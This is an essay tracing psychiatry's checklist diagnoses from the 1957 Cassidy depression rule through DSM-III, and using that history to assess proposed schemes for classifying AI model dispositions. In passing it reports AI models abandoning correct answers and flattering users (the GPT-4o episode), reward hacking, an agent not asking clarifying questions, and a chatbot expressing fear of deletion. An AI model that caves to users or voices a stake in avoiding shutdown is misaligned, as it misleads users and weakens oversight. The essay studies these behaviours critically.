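# Psychiatry's checklist diagnoses as a precedent for defining sycophancy, deception and other dispositions of AI models

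## How psychiatry came to define disorders by checklist

Operational criteria are explicit rules for applying a label. They specify which observable signs a case must show, how many, and for how long. In psychiatry they are checklists. A patient with a low mood, for example, is diagnosed with depression if they also have at least a set number of symptoms from a list, but not if they have one fewer. A group of psychiatrists in St. Louis published the first broad set of such rules, the Feighner criteria, in 1972. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) put similar rules into the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, known as DSM-III. The reformers wanted two psychiatrists who saw the same patient to reach the same diagnosis. Such agreement does not show that the labels pick out real conditions, and psychiatrists still argue about whether they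 do. People who study AI language models now write similar rules for traits such as sycophancy and deception, and the psychiatric argument is the closest precedent they have.

### Diagnosis in the 1950s

By the mid-1950s psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry. Nearly every head of a university psychiatry department favoured it, and the more prestigious training programmes expected young psychiatrists to undergo analysis themselves. Analysts had little use for diagnosis. *DSM-III and the Revolution in the Classification of Mental Illness* (Mayes and Horwitz, 2005) explains that they saw a symptom as the disguised expression of a conflict, which could be understood only through the patient's own history. Karl Menninger, a leading psychiatrist of the time, held that all mental disorders were the same process, a failure to adapt to one's surroundings, and that they differed in severity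 rather than being separate diseases.

The first two editions of the DSM, from 1952 and 1968, suited this outlook. Each was about 130 pages long and described every disorder in a short paragraph. *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III* (Cooper and Blashfield, 2018) contrasts their wording with that of the third edition. DSM-III might require three months where the early manuals have a "prolonged course", and it gives a number where they call symptoms "common" or "typical".

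This vagueness made it hard to study treatments. In 1953 the APA held a three-day conference to plan research on psychiatric treatments, and the participants admitted that nobody could judge whether a treatment worked, because the field had no standard criteria for diagnosis or outcome. Studies from 1949 onwards had found that two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis only slightly more often than they would by chance. Few psychiatrists were concerned. Robert Spitzer, the New York psychiatrist who later ran the DSM-III project, remembered that in the 1960s the APA scheduled talks on diagnosis for the last afternoon of its annual meeting, and that no one came.

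The psychiatry department at Washington University in St. Louis was one of the few exceptions. Eli Robins, George Winokur and Samuel Guze, who shaped it from the early 1950s, distrusted any claim without replicable evidence. Robins had trained in Boston under Mandel Cohen, a psychiatrist who studied common disorders by asking every patient the same questions. In 1956 and 1957, Robins and a younger colleague, George Murphy, used that method to study suicide. They asked the relatives, friends and doctors of people who had killed themselves a fixed set of questions from a booklet, and wrote down the answers word for word. The two men then analysed the interviews independently. When they had too little evidence for a diagnosis, they recorded the case as "undiagnosed". They concluded that about 95% of the dead had been psychiatrically ill.

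The suicide study was probably not the first use of explicit diagnostic criteria in American psychiatry, although Murphy later described it that way. In 1950, Cohen and his colleagues had already defined neurocirculatory asthenia, an anxiety condition that doctors knew from soldiers, as breathing trouble plus symptoms from two of three listed groups. The suicide study's reception does show the low standing of diagnosis at the time. The editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry* accepted the paper but removed nearly all the diagnostic terms from the text. Robins put them back in the footnotes and figure captions.

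### Six of ten, then five of eight

The modern checklist for depression goes back to a paper that Cohen published in 1957 with W. L. Cassidy and two others. The paper compared 100 manic-depressive patients with 50 medical patients. Under their rule, a patient had to have made at least one statement of changed mood and to have six of ten symptoms: slow thinking, poor appetite, constipation, insomnia, tiredness, loss of concentration, suicidal ideas, weight loss, reduced interest in sex, and a group of signs of agitation such as pacing and wringing the hands. More than twenty years later, the psychiatrist Dennis Charney asked Cassidy why he had chosen six, and Cassidy said that "it sounded about right."

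John Feighner came to St. Louis as a trainee in 1966. In 1967 he proposed an article reviewing the papers that the department required every trainee to read. Robins, Winokur and Guze liked the idea and brought in Robert Woodruff, a junior member of the faculty, and Rodrigo Muñoz, another trainee. At their first meeting the six agreed that the definitions in the papers were often vague or incomplete, and over the following months they turned the review into a new set of criteria. Feighner surveyed the literature on each disorder and drafted an outline, which the group revised until everyone accepted it. Muñoz could not remember the group ever taking a vote. The meetings went on for about nine months, according to Feighner.

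They began with depression, working from Cassidy's list. Robins had constipation removed because, although it is common in depressed patients, most constipated people are not depressed. The group added self-reproach or guilt, which appeared repeatedly in surveys of patients and balanced a list that leaned towards bodily complaints. They widened insomnia to "sleep difficulty", so sleeping too much also counted. The group also merged loss of appetite and weight loss into one item, and slow thinking and poor concentration into another.

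That left eight symptoms. An adapted text of the rule, in INHN's *Research Diagnostic Criteria* (an appendix from a network for the history of neuropsychopharmacology), gives them as follows:

- poor appetite or weight loss
- sleep difficulty
- loss of energy
- agitation or slowing down
- loss of interest in usual activities, or reduced sexual drive
- self-reproach or guilt
- trouble thinking or concentrating
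- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A patient needed a low, irritable or fearful mood and five of the eight symptoms for a "definite" case, or four for a "probable" one. The illness had to last at least a month, and it could not follow an existing psychiatric condition such as schizophrenia or alcoholism. Some symptoms had their own cut-offs. Weight loss, for instance, counted if it reached two pounds a week, or ten pounds a year in someone who was not dieting.

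The list of eight symptoms is a polythetic definition, which means that a patient must have enough of the symptoms but no particular one. The rule as a whole is only partly polythetic, because it also requires low mood. Two patients who each have five of the eight symptoms may share only two. Guze defended polythetic definitions a few years later, arguing that psychiatric disorders rarely have one sign that every patient shows. He compared them to many categories in biology, whose members have many features in common but no single feature that all of them share.

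The St. Louis group relied on clinical judgement to set the number of items needed for a diagnosis, and had little evidence for it. Its cut-off of five items out of eight (62.5%) was close to the 60% that Cassidy had required of his list. The historians of the criteria, two of whom had worked in the department at the time, knew of no study in which the group had tested that cut-off, the six months of illness required for schizophrenia, or the three symptom groups out of four required for a definite diagnosis of alcoholism. The group did use data, where it had them, to help decide which items to include. Guze and his colleagues had once included questions about how much and how often a person drank, but they dropped these after going back over 96 people diagnosed with alcoholism and finding that leaving the questions out did not affect the diagnosis.

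In January 1972, Feighner and five colleagues published criteria for 14 psychiatric illnesses and for secondary depression, which is depression in someone who already has another illness. Later writers count 15 or 16 conditions. Feighner's group expected other researchers to test and change the criteria, and warned against taking them for "a final, closed system".

### The Hempel story

Many writers trace this style of definition to the philosopher Carl Hempel. In 1959 Hempel, then at Princeton, spoke about classification in science to a conference of psychiatrists and psychologists. He recommended operational definitions, which give any investigator an objective way to decide whether a term applies to a particular case. For example, "harder than" can mean that one mineral scratches another. Allan Frances, who chaired the work on the fourth edition of the DSM, was among those who credited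 Hempel with inspiring the third edition.

Cooper and Blashfield call this a myth, and their evidence is good. None of the eight people who wrote the Feighner criteria and their successor, the Research Diagnostic Criteria, heard or cited the talk. When asked, Muñoz and Spitzer both denied that Hempel had influenced them. Hempel also did not propose counting symptoms. He expected classifications based on observable features to be replaced by classifications based on theory as a science matured.

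Cooper and Blashfield suggest that psychiatry's checklists came from rheumatology. In the 1940s doctors were already diagnosing rheumatic fever by rules that required a certain number of signs from a list, and Cohen had worked on rheumatic heart disease early in his career, before he taught Robins. The link from rheumatology to Cohen is a guess based on his career, since nobody has produced a statement from him about where he got the idea. Documents and the memories of the people involved support the later links, from Cohen to Robins and from Cassidy's list to Feighner's. On this account, the checklist entered psychiatry as a practical way for doctors to sort cases, and Guze supplied the theory afterwards.

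### From research tool to official manual

The 1972 paper benefited from its timing. That year, a large research programme on the biology of depression needed to make sure that "depressed" meant the same thing at each of its sites. Spitzer led that work with the psychologist Jean Endicott, and one of the programme's directors suggested that he talk to Robins. Spitzer recalled going to St. Louis six times. He and Endicott came away convinced that they should write explicit criteria for many disorders at once, and that the course of an illness mattered as well as its symptoms on the day of the interview. They also remembered Robins asking for the evidence each time they wanted to add a category.

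Spitzer, Endicott and Robins called the result the Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC), which covered 25 major categories. For depression they kept the eight items and both cut-offs but changed other requirements. A pervasive loss of interest or pleasure could now count in place of low mood, and weight gain counted alongside weight loss. A definite case now required two weeks of illness instead of a month. The patient also had to have sought help, taken medication or functioned worse in daily life. *Research diagnostic criteria* (1978) reported high agreement among raters who used the new rules.

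In 1974 the APA had already appointed Spitzer to coordinate a revision of DSM-II, at first only to bring its terms into line with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. According to Mayes and Horwitz, he filled the task force with psychiatrists and psychologists committed to diagnostic research. With the Feighner criteria and the RDC as precedents, he persuaded them to use operational criteria throughout the manual. One member objected that such criteria belonged only in research. Spitzer and colleagues argued in print that the largest source of disagreement between psychiatrists was that they used different rules to turn the same observations into a diagnosis. They expected routine diagnosis to become more reliable and more valid if the manual supplied the rules.

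DSM-III, published in 1980, listed 265 diagnoses in 494 pages. Its criteria for a depressive episode required two weeks of low mood or loss of interest, plus four of eight other symptoms, according to *Mental health progress requires causal diagnostic nosology and scalable causal discovery*.

| Rule for depression | Entry condition | Symptoms required | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy and colleagues, 1957 | a statement of changed mood | 6 of 10 | none stated |
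| Feighner criteria, 1972 | low, irritable or fearful mood | 5 of 8 (probable: 4) | one month |
| RDC, 1978 version | low mood or pervasive loss of interest | 5 of 8 (probable: 4) | two weeks (probable: one) |
| DSM-III, 1980 | low mood or loss of interest | 4 of 8 | two weeks |

Supporters greeted the manual as a scientific advance, and Gerald Klerman, then the most senior psychiatrist in the federal government, called it a "victory for science". Mayes and Horwitz argue that it rested on no new knowledge about mental illness and was a response to pressures on the profession in the 1970s: insurers wanted to pay for definite illnesses rather than general unhappiness, psychologists and social workers offered the same talking therapies for less money, and drug companies needed specific diseases for their products to treat. Spitzer (1989), in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*,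 gives a more practical reason. The RDC had "tested the water", and clinicians and researchers had seen that precise rules worked better than vague descriptions. These explanations are compatible. The table fits Mayes and Horwitz's point about knowledge fairly well, since the threshold for diagnosing depression changed at every step although its causes were no better understood.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

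Reliability is the degree to which independent raters or repeated measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a label or score captures the property it is meant to capture, such as depression. That property is called a construct.

One of the original Feighner categories shows that a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. The 1972 list included homosexuality, with criteria as explicit as the rest: persistent homosexual experience after the age of 18, with exceptions for transsexual patients and for people who had such experience only in prison. Two psychiatrists with the same case history would seldom have disagreed about whether it met those criteria. In December 1973 the trustees of the APA voted to remove homosexuality from the manual, and the members upheld the decision the next year. The dispute was about whether being gay was a disorder, not whether psychiatrists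 could tell who was gay. Justman (2020), in *Buried in Silence*, adds that the category failed every test of validity the St. Louis group professed, including follow-up and family studies, and that neither side in the debate mentioned the 1972 paper.

Reliability still matters because it limits validity. If two raters often give the same patient different labels, at least one of them is often wrong. The psychiatrists who developed DSM-III relied on this reasoning when they decided to work on reliability first. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), they knew that their categories needed validation but had little information to validate them with, and they hoped validation would follow once psychiatrists agreed on which patients they were talking about. Robins and Guze had suggested in 1970 what evidence could be used for validation, such as the course of an illness and whether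 it runs in families.

Measuring agreement takes some care, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this, and Spitzer helped to develop the version that psychiatrists used for DSM-III. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each said "yes" at the same rate as before but answered independently of the other.

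Suppose two raters judge 100 cases and agree on 90 of them. If each rater says "yes" to half the cases, they would both say "yes" by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "no" in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each rater instead says "yes" to only 10% of the cases, they would both say "yes" by chance in 1% of cases and both say "no" in 81%, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, although the raters still agree on 90 cases.

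| | Each labels 50 of 100 positive | Each labels 10 of 100 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The top row shows the reason for the difference. In the first case, when one rater finds the condition, the other agrees nine times out of ten. In the second, the other agrees only half the time, and the high raw agreement comes almost entirely from the many people both raters judge not to have the condition. When a condition is rare, then, two raters can agree 90% of the time overall and still often disagree about who has it. For the same reason, a kappa from a clinic where most patients are depressed cannot be compared directly with one from a sample where few are.

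### The same method applied to models

Researchers who study AI language models now label behaviour "sycophantic" or "deceptive" from written rules. A rule might count an answer as sycophantic if the model gives up a correct statement because the user objects to it. The researchers have people or another language model apply the rule to a sample of answers, then report how often the behaviour occurred. Often they also want to conclude that the model has a disposition, a tendency to behave that way across many situations, much as a psychiatrist infers a disorder from symptoms. But even when two raters agree almost perfectly on which answers fit the rule, researchers may not know whether the model would do the same in a different kind of conversation, or whether flattering a user and giving in to one have the same cause. Whoever writes the rule must also decide how much of the behaviour is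 enough for the label, as Cassidy did when he settled on six symptoms.

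## The case for agreeing on criteria before causes are known

Nobody knew what caused depression or schizophrenia when psychiatrists wrote DSM-III. They argued for writing criteria anyway, because nobody would find the causes while each research group meant something different by the words. In its strongest form, the argument is only that good research requires agreement on criteria. It leaves open whether any particular category will turn out to be real.

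### Low agreement limits what research can find

Spitzer made the argument with Joseph Fleiss, a statistician who worked with him in New York. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), they defined the validity of a diagnostic system as its usefulness for communicating about symptoms, causes, the course of an illness and treatment. They granted that psychiatrists could agree on useless diagnoses, but wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid."

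A simple model shows how far that inference holds. Suppose that half the patients in a clinic have a certain condition, and that each psychiatrist labels any patient correctly with probability p. If the psychiatrists make their mistakes independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (2p − 1)². Suppose also that 60% of people with the condition recover on a certain drug, but only 20% of people without the condition do. The table shows what a researcher would see if she had to rely on the psychiatrists' labels.

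| Chance that a psychiatrist is right | Kappa | Recovery among those labelled ill | Recovery among those labelled well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 90% | 0.64 | 56% | 24% | 32 points |
| 70% | 0.16 | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 40% | none |

As agreement falls, the gap between the groups shrinks. At a kappa of 0.16, the researcher would need about seven times as many patients to detect it as she would with perfect labels. Spitzer and Fleiss were therefore right that poor agreement damages research, and a field in that state could easily miss a treatment that works. But "must be invalid" is too strong, because even at that kappa the people labelled ill recover more often than the others, and in this model a label becomes useless only when kappa reaches zero.

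The model also assumes that psychiatrists make their mistakes independently, but everyone who follows a bad written rule makes the same mistakes. Suppose a manual defined depression as losing five kilograms in two months. Two doctors with scales would agree almost perfectly, but they would miss many depressed people and wrongly diagnose others who had lost weight because of cancer or a diet. Their diagnoses could easily be less accurate than the rough clinical judgements that the rule replaced.

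### Why psychiatrists disagree

Written criteria will raise agreement only if psychiatrists disagree because they use different criteria, and they might disagree for other reasons. Spitzer and his colleagues distinguished five sources of disagreement. This table lists them under the names used in *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran*.

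| Source | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient has changed between the two interviews | Both psychiatrists judge the same interview |
| Occasion | The psychiatrists see different episodes of the illness | Both judge the same episode |
| Information | One asks about alcohol or talks to the patient's wife, and the other does not | A fixed set of questions and informants |
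| Observation | Both hear a flat answer, and only one takes it as a sign of low mood | Training on shared cases |
| Criterion | Both record the same symptoms but apply different rules to them | Written criteria |

Written criteria directly address only the last row. They may help a little with information, since a psychiatrist who has to count eight symptoms has a reason to ask about all eight. The other sources of disagreement need other remedies. For example, *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations* describes an attempt to get experts to agree on how far mental illness limits a person's capacity to work. The process combined a semi-structured interview with agreed definitions of severity and practice on cases in small groups. The researchers also planned to film the interviews, so that a change in the claimant could not cause a disagreement.

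The case for DSM-III therefore depended on how much of the disagreement came from differences in criteria. In *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III*, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) called these differences the largest source and cited studies in which specified criteria had made diagnoses more reliable. If they were right, a new manual could remove most of the disagreement.

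Recent evidence suggests that sources of disagreement other than differing criteria matter more than hoped. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in countries that officially use the same manual. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Differences in information cannot explain this, because the doctors read identical text. Some may have diagnosed from memory instead of checking the criteria, so the fault may lie partly in how doctors use the manual. Even so, publishing shared criteria did not remove the disagreement.

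### What shared criteria offer researchers

The most immediate benefit of shared criteria is that researchers can compare their patients. In the 1970s, as Boberg and colleagues recount, a joint American and British project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. A drug trial on "schizophrenic" patients in New York might then have included people whom a London psychiatrist would have called manic. If the drug failed in London, researchers without shared criteria could not tell whether it was ineffective or whether the two trials had tested it on different illnesses.

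Criteria that do not mention causes also let people with opposing theories study the same patients, which is perhaps the best argument for settling criteria first. DSM-III came out when several theories of mental illness competed, with little evidence to decide between them. Describing disorders by their symptoms let psychiatrists sidestep that dispute, according to a 2026 article on the future of the manual in Psychiatric Times. If psychiatrists defined depression as anger turned against the self, every depressed patient would be angry at himself by definition, and no study could show that the theory was wrong. If an analyst and a biochemist both start from "low mood and five of these eight symptoms", each can look for the cause they expect in the same patients and may fail to find it.

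Findings can then, in principle, accumulate. By 1989, the Feighner paper had 3,925 citations and DSM-III had 8,220, according to counts printed with an essay by Spitzer. These counts show that researchers adopted the definitions, but not that they learned much from them. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, a report on tests of the manual's 2013 edition, goes further, crediting the focus on reliability with improving communication between clinicians and making productive research more feasible.

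Explicit criteria are also easier to correct. Feighner's group presented theirs as provisional and open to testing. If a rule requires a month of illness, a researcher can change it to two weeks, count how many more patients qualify and check whether they respond to the same treatment. A criterion as vague as "a prolonged course" can't be tested this way. Spitzer thought the process was working because each revision of the manual could draw on more data and clinical experience than the last.

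The main disappointment is that checklists have not led to a classification based on causes, which was largely why psychiatrists wanted reliable diagnoses. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* concludes that this goal "failed to materialize", as the 1994 and 2013 editions of the manual made clear. A defender can reply that agreement was only a first step, and that psychiatrists might know less if they had kept the old definitions. That may be true, but it is hard to test because most of the profession moved to checklists at the same time. If it is true, reliable criteria could be worth having even if the causes are never found.

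### The same argument for models

Researchers do not know in any detail why language models behave as they do, so the same argument applies to them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise ordinary remarks and give up correct positions when users objected. Jeong (2026) observes in *M-CARE* that people described the episode as a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, over-optimisation, or reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted). Nobody had a standard way to check whether other models had a milder form of the problem. If one laboratory counts flattery as sycophancy and another counts only giving in to objections, their published rates cannot be compared, just as the New York and London trials could not be.

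Written criteria might help more with models than with patients. Two clinicians can disagree because they saw a patient on different days or asked different questions, whereas two raters can read the same saved conversation with a model. The raters can still interpret the model's tone differently or apply different rules, but written criteria give them the same rules. The advantage disappears when two teams write their own test conversations, because each team then has different information about the model.

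Three recent proposals borrow openly from psychiatry or medicine. Jeong's M-CARE is a format for case reports on models. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is a catalogue of AI "dysfunctions" with its own Latin names. DSA-1 (*Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders version 1*) is a website that accompanies the article *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), which cites DSM-III as an example of how clear criteria make diagnosis consistent.

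| Scheme | Contents | How it groups them | Test of agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-CARE | 20 cases in five categories | by claimed mechanism | none reported |
| Psychopathia Machinalis | 32 dysfunctions on seven axes | by area of function, from knowledge to values | one small pilot |
| DSA-1 | 45 disorders in nine chapters | by area of function, from perception to security | none reported, proposed for later |

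An M-CARE report has 13 sections and follows the order of a medical case report. It begins with the model's version and instructions and the behaviour that prompted the report, followed by findings, diagnosis and alternative explanations, then treatment, prognosis and follow-up. One section records the model's own account of what it did. The report also assesses the case on four axes, which Jeong modelled on a similar system in DSM-III. The axes cover the model's default behaviour, the instructions it has received, whether those instructions work with or against the default, and the context, such as earlier conversation and the type of task.

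Unlike DSM-III, M-CARE bases its categories on causes. Jeong argues that two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions pressed it to answer, and that the two need different repairs. He groups sycophancy with failing to ask for clarification and failing to stop a pointless task because he attributes all three to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Psychopathia Machinalis* also requires each dysfunction to have a plausible and distinct cause.

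Jeong is right that the repair depends on the cause. But somebody has to establish the cause first, and the case he describes most fully in this category shows how little evidence he had. An AI agent called Hazel_OC, active on a social platform called Moltbook, recorded 312 instructions from its human partner. It rated 76 of them as ambiguous and reported that it had asked no clarifying questions about them. The agent also supplied the explanation, that RLHF had taught it to hide uncertainty. If that explanation is wrong, the case is in the wrong category. A label that described only the behaviour would still be correct, which is why DSM-III left causes out.

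*DSA-1* (Kato, 2025) comes closer to their approach. Its entry on sycophancy lists the diagnostic criteria separately from the "presumed mechanism", so a rater can apply the criteria without accepting the theory. However, its definitions were based on little expert debate. Kato explains that the project used ChatGPT-4o to draft cases and classifications, then revised them by hand using two psychiatric classifications. According to the accompanying article, no group of experts had agreed on the result. Feighner's group, by comparison, met for about nine months.

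### Diagnosing a model with sycophancy

DSA-1 also has yes-or-no flowcharts for reaching a diagnosis. On the path to sycophancy in *Diagnostic Flowcharts and Decision Trees*, the rater first decides whether the AI has a problem with dialogue or communication. If it does, she decides whether it agrees with users excessively, at the expense of truth or consistency. If she answers "yes" again, the diagnosis is "Pathological Sycophancy Disorder". The path ends there, so she never reaches the later question about refusing reasonable requests, even if the model also refuses them.

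The flowchart leaves the rater to decide what "excessively" means. The fuller criteria in *Chapter F* of the site include two tests. In one, the rater makes a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. The response "is considered problematic" if the model "affirms misinformation by saying 'That's correct'". In the other, the rater objects to the model's answer and sees whether it "easily changes its stance". A model has the disorder if it "systematically alters its responses to match user opinions".

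Suppose a rater applies these criteria to a chatbot. She tells it that the Earth is flat, and it disagrees. She then asks ten factual questions, gets ten correct answers and objects to each without giving a reason. The chatbot keeps seven of its answers but apologises and changes the other three. She might diagnose sycophancy because the chatbot gave in repeatedly. A colleague with the same transcript might decide that three times in ten is not systematic, or that a model that passed the first test cannot have the disorder. The criteria allow either conclusion because they do not specify how many questions to ask, how often a model must give in, or what to do when the results of the two tests conflict. The numerical severity scale in DSA-1's *Full Classification Overview* does not supply the missing cut-off, because it grades how badly a disorder harms people.

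The two raters have the same information and have noticed the same things. They disagree about the rule, which is the one kind of disagreement that written criteria can prevent. The Feighner rule for depression requires a minimum number of symptoms. A comparable rule for sycophancy might require that a model abandon at least three of ten correct answers after objections that contain no argument. Raters would then agree far more often, and a researcher who thought the cut-off too low could raise it and count again. The condition that the objections contain no argument matters as much as the number, because a model should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake.

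### How much evidence the schemes have

Jeong acknowledges that his evidence is weak, and M-CARE includes a four-level scale for grading it. Eight of the 20 cases are at Level 1, which covers self-reports and anecdotes. All eight come from Hazel_OC, and Jeong warns that four of the conditions he named from its reports might be aspects of a single pattern in one agent. Eleven cases are at Level 2, which covers structured observation with partial controls, and one is a controlled experiment at Level 3. None has reached Level 4, which requires another research group to replicate the result. A single group documented all the cases, and Jeong reports no test of whether independent raters would give them the same diagnoses.

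In the controlled experiment, two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Without special instructions they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and the other to defend itself, cooperation fell to about 20%. Each condition had only ten matches, but the difference is large enough to be good evidence that instructions can reverse a model's usual behaviour in this game.

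Jeong then ranked five games by the effect of instructions, using an index from 0 to 1, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker. In three of the games the raw measure changed by almost the same amount: 0.22 in Avalon (a hidden-role game), 0.22 in Codenames (a word game) and 0.24 in chess. After rescaling, their index values are 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. Jeong cautions that only the order of the games is meaningful, but for these three the order comes from the rescaling rather than the raw changes. Readers can spot the problem because he printed his calculations, a small example of the benefit that defenders claim for explicit definitions.

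Only *Psychopathia Machinalis* reports a test of agreement. Twelve colleagues with some knowledge of AI read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best diagnosis for each from three options. On average, participants picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. For one pair of participants who called themselves experts, kappa was 0.70, about the level Spitzer and Fleiss had required for satisfactory agreement.

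The study's design made agreement easy. Each participant's own vote counted toward the most popular answer. Participants chose among three diagnoses instead of all 32, and they could not answer that none applied. Some descriptions nearly contained the answer. The one about LaMDA, a Google chatbot, mentions it "expressing fear of deletion", and one of the options was an anxiety disorder defined as fear of being shut down or deleted. Another description concerns an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, and participants had to give it an AI diagnosis even though no AI system does anything in the story. Three of the twelve participants described themselves as experts, but the paper reports kappa for only one of the three possible pairs.

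A harder test would give raters full transcripts, including some of ordinary behaviour, and let them choose any label or none. The article on DSA-1 proposes similar future work, in which expert panels would agree on minimal criteria, raters would apply them to shared cases, and researchers would calculate kappa and use it to revise the criteria.

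## The case that checklists turned working categories into assumed diseases

DSM-III was meant to be corrected by later evidence. Its introduction, which Andreasen (2006) quotes in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*, describes the manual as "only one still frame" in a continuing effort to understand mental disorders. It acknowledges that most of the criteria rested on clinical judgement and that nobody had fully validated them. Critics argue that psychiatrists ignored this warning and came to treat the categories as diseases known to exist, an error called reification. Reification made the categories harder to correct, because researchers looked for the cause of "schizophrenia" without asking whether the name picked out the right group of patients.

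### How criteria can hide their own mistakes

The main statement of the argument is Steven Hyman's *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010). Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, grants that psychiatry badly needed reliable diagnoses by the mid-twentieth century, partly because new treatments were appearing. But psychiatrists wrote the criteria when the science was "embryonic" and could not supply valid definitions. The criteria then came to dominate thinking about mental disorders in clinics, research, drug development and the law. He thinks a system meant to give psychiatrists a shared language also put "epistemic blinders" on them, and he concludes that they will not reach valid diagnoses by refining the existing criteria or adding new disorders.

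Diagnostic categories could hide a cause that two conditions share. Suppose that 20% of people with schizophrenia carry a certain genetic variant, as do 20% of people with bipolar disorder and 10% of healthy people. One research group compares patients who meet the criteria for schizophrenia with healthy volunteers, finds the variant twice as often in the patients, and reports a genetic risk factor for schizophrenia. Another group does the same with bipolar patients and reports a risk factor for bipolar disorder. Both results are correct, and each seems to confirm that the group's category has a biological basis. Neither group has reason to suspect that the two conditions share a cause until someone compares the two sets of patients, or at least the two sets of results.

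To test whether a boundary between two disorders is real, researchers need to compare patients from both sides of it, including those who fit neither description well. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, found that psychiatrists had seldom done this, although the statistical methods had existed for more than 50 years. Researchers had a reason to stay within the official categories because funders and journal editors pressed them to use the official definitions.

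Researchers still found evidence against DSM-III's boundaries between disorders. About thirty years after the manual appeared, Scientific American's *Slipping the 'Cognitive Straitjacket' of Psychiatric Diagnosis* cited a large body of such evidence from family and genetic research. A Swedish team studied 7,982 pairs of twins and found that autism shares many of its genetic risks with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), tic disorders and learning disorders. An American team studied 1,069 pairs of eleven-year-old twins and their parents. They found that the same inherited risks appeared as antisocial behaviour, alcoholism or drug dependence in the parents, and as ADHD or disorders of conduct in the children.

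Both teams worked with familiar diagnoses and still found that those diagnoses shared risks. Research using the criteria could therefore expose their faults, provided that researchers looked at several diagnoses in the same families, so it is too strong to claim that it never could. The evidence better supports a weaker version of Hyman's argument, that the criteria delayed such studies and did little to help researchers find better categories.

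### Using a name as an explanation

Reification also leads people to mistake a description for a cause. *ADHD and reification* (te Meerman, Freedman and Batstra, 2022) collects examples from textbooks, research articles, websites and videos. Under the manual, a child may qualify for ADHD with six of nine signs of inattention, or six of nine signs of hyperactivity, if some further conditions are met. Suppose a teacher asks why a boy keeps leaving his seat, and a psychologist answers that he has ADHD. If the psychologist knows this only because the boy leaves his seat and does similar things, she has named his behaviour without explaining it. One example in the paper is the claim that ADHD affects performance at school, although trouble at school or in other areas of life is already a condition for the diagnosis.

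The researchers found a related mistake in descriptions of brain scans. The largest study of brain anatomy in ADHD reported small average differences between people with and without the diagnosis, and concluded that patients "have altered brains". But many people with the diagnosis have larger brains than many people without it, so an average difference does not show that each person with the diagnosis has a brain disorder.

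These examples show how writers reify a diagnosis, but not how often, because te Meerman and colleagues chose sources that illustrated the problem. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* gives other evidence that the habit was common. It recounts that Allen Frances and his colleagues, who were then preparing the fourth edition of the manual, complained in 1990 that many people reified the DSM-III criteria even though most of the criteria rested on expert opinion.

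Defenders of diagnosis reply that a psychiatrist can suppose that a condition underlies the symptoms without assuming it as a fact. Pies and Ruffalo call this supposition a testable hypothesis, which researchers can check against evidence such as the course of the illness. Schleim (2022), in *Why mental disorders are brain disorders. And why they are not*, objects that the search for biological markers already presupposes that the categories reflect biology. But a researcher can look for a marker to find out whether a category has one. She must then be willing to count failure against the category, and Schleim reports that the search for reliable markers has so far failed.

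Researchers can just as easily give the same circular explanation for a language model's behavior. A researcher might say that a chatbot withdrew a correct answer because it is sycophantic, when she called it sycophantic only because it withdrew correct answers. The label begins to become useful when it predicts behavior she did not use to assign it, such as whether the chatbot will also overpraise a bad essay.

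### What clinicians stop recording

Nancy Andreasen, who helped to lead the work on DSM-III, came to believe that it had damaged phenomenology, the skill on which it depended. She uses the term to mean the close study of patients' symptoms and of the thoughts and emotions behind them. The DSM-III criteria were meant as "gatekeepers", the minimum needed for a diagnosis, not as a full description of an illness. But the manual became the main textbook in many training programmes, and examiners tested students on the criteria. According to Andreasen, students no longer learned about symptoms missing from the lists, and many clinicians reduced history-taking to going through a checklist.

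If she is right, the criteria become harder to correct. Suppose many depressed patients feel that their surroundings are unreal, and those who do tend to recover more slowly. This feeling is not among the eight symptoms in the Feighner criteria. A psychiatrist who asks only about the eight will not record it, so a researcher who later reviews the files will find no evidence that it should be added.

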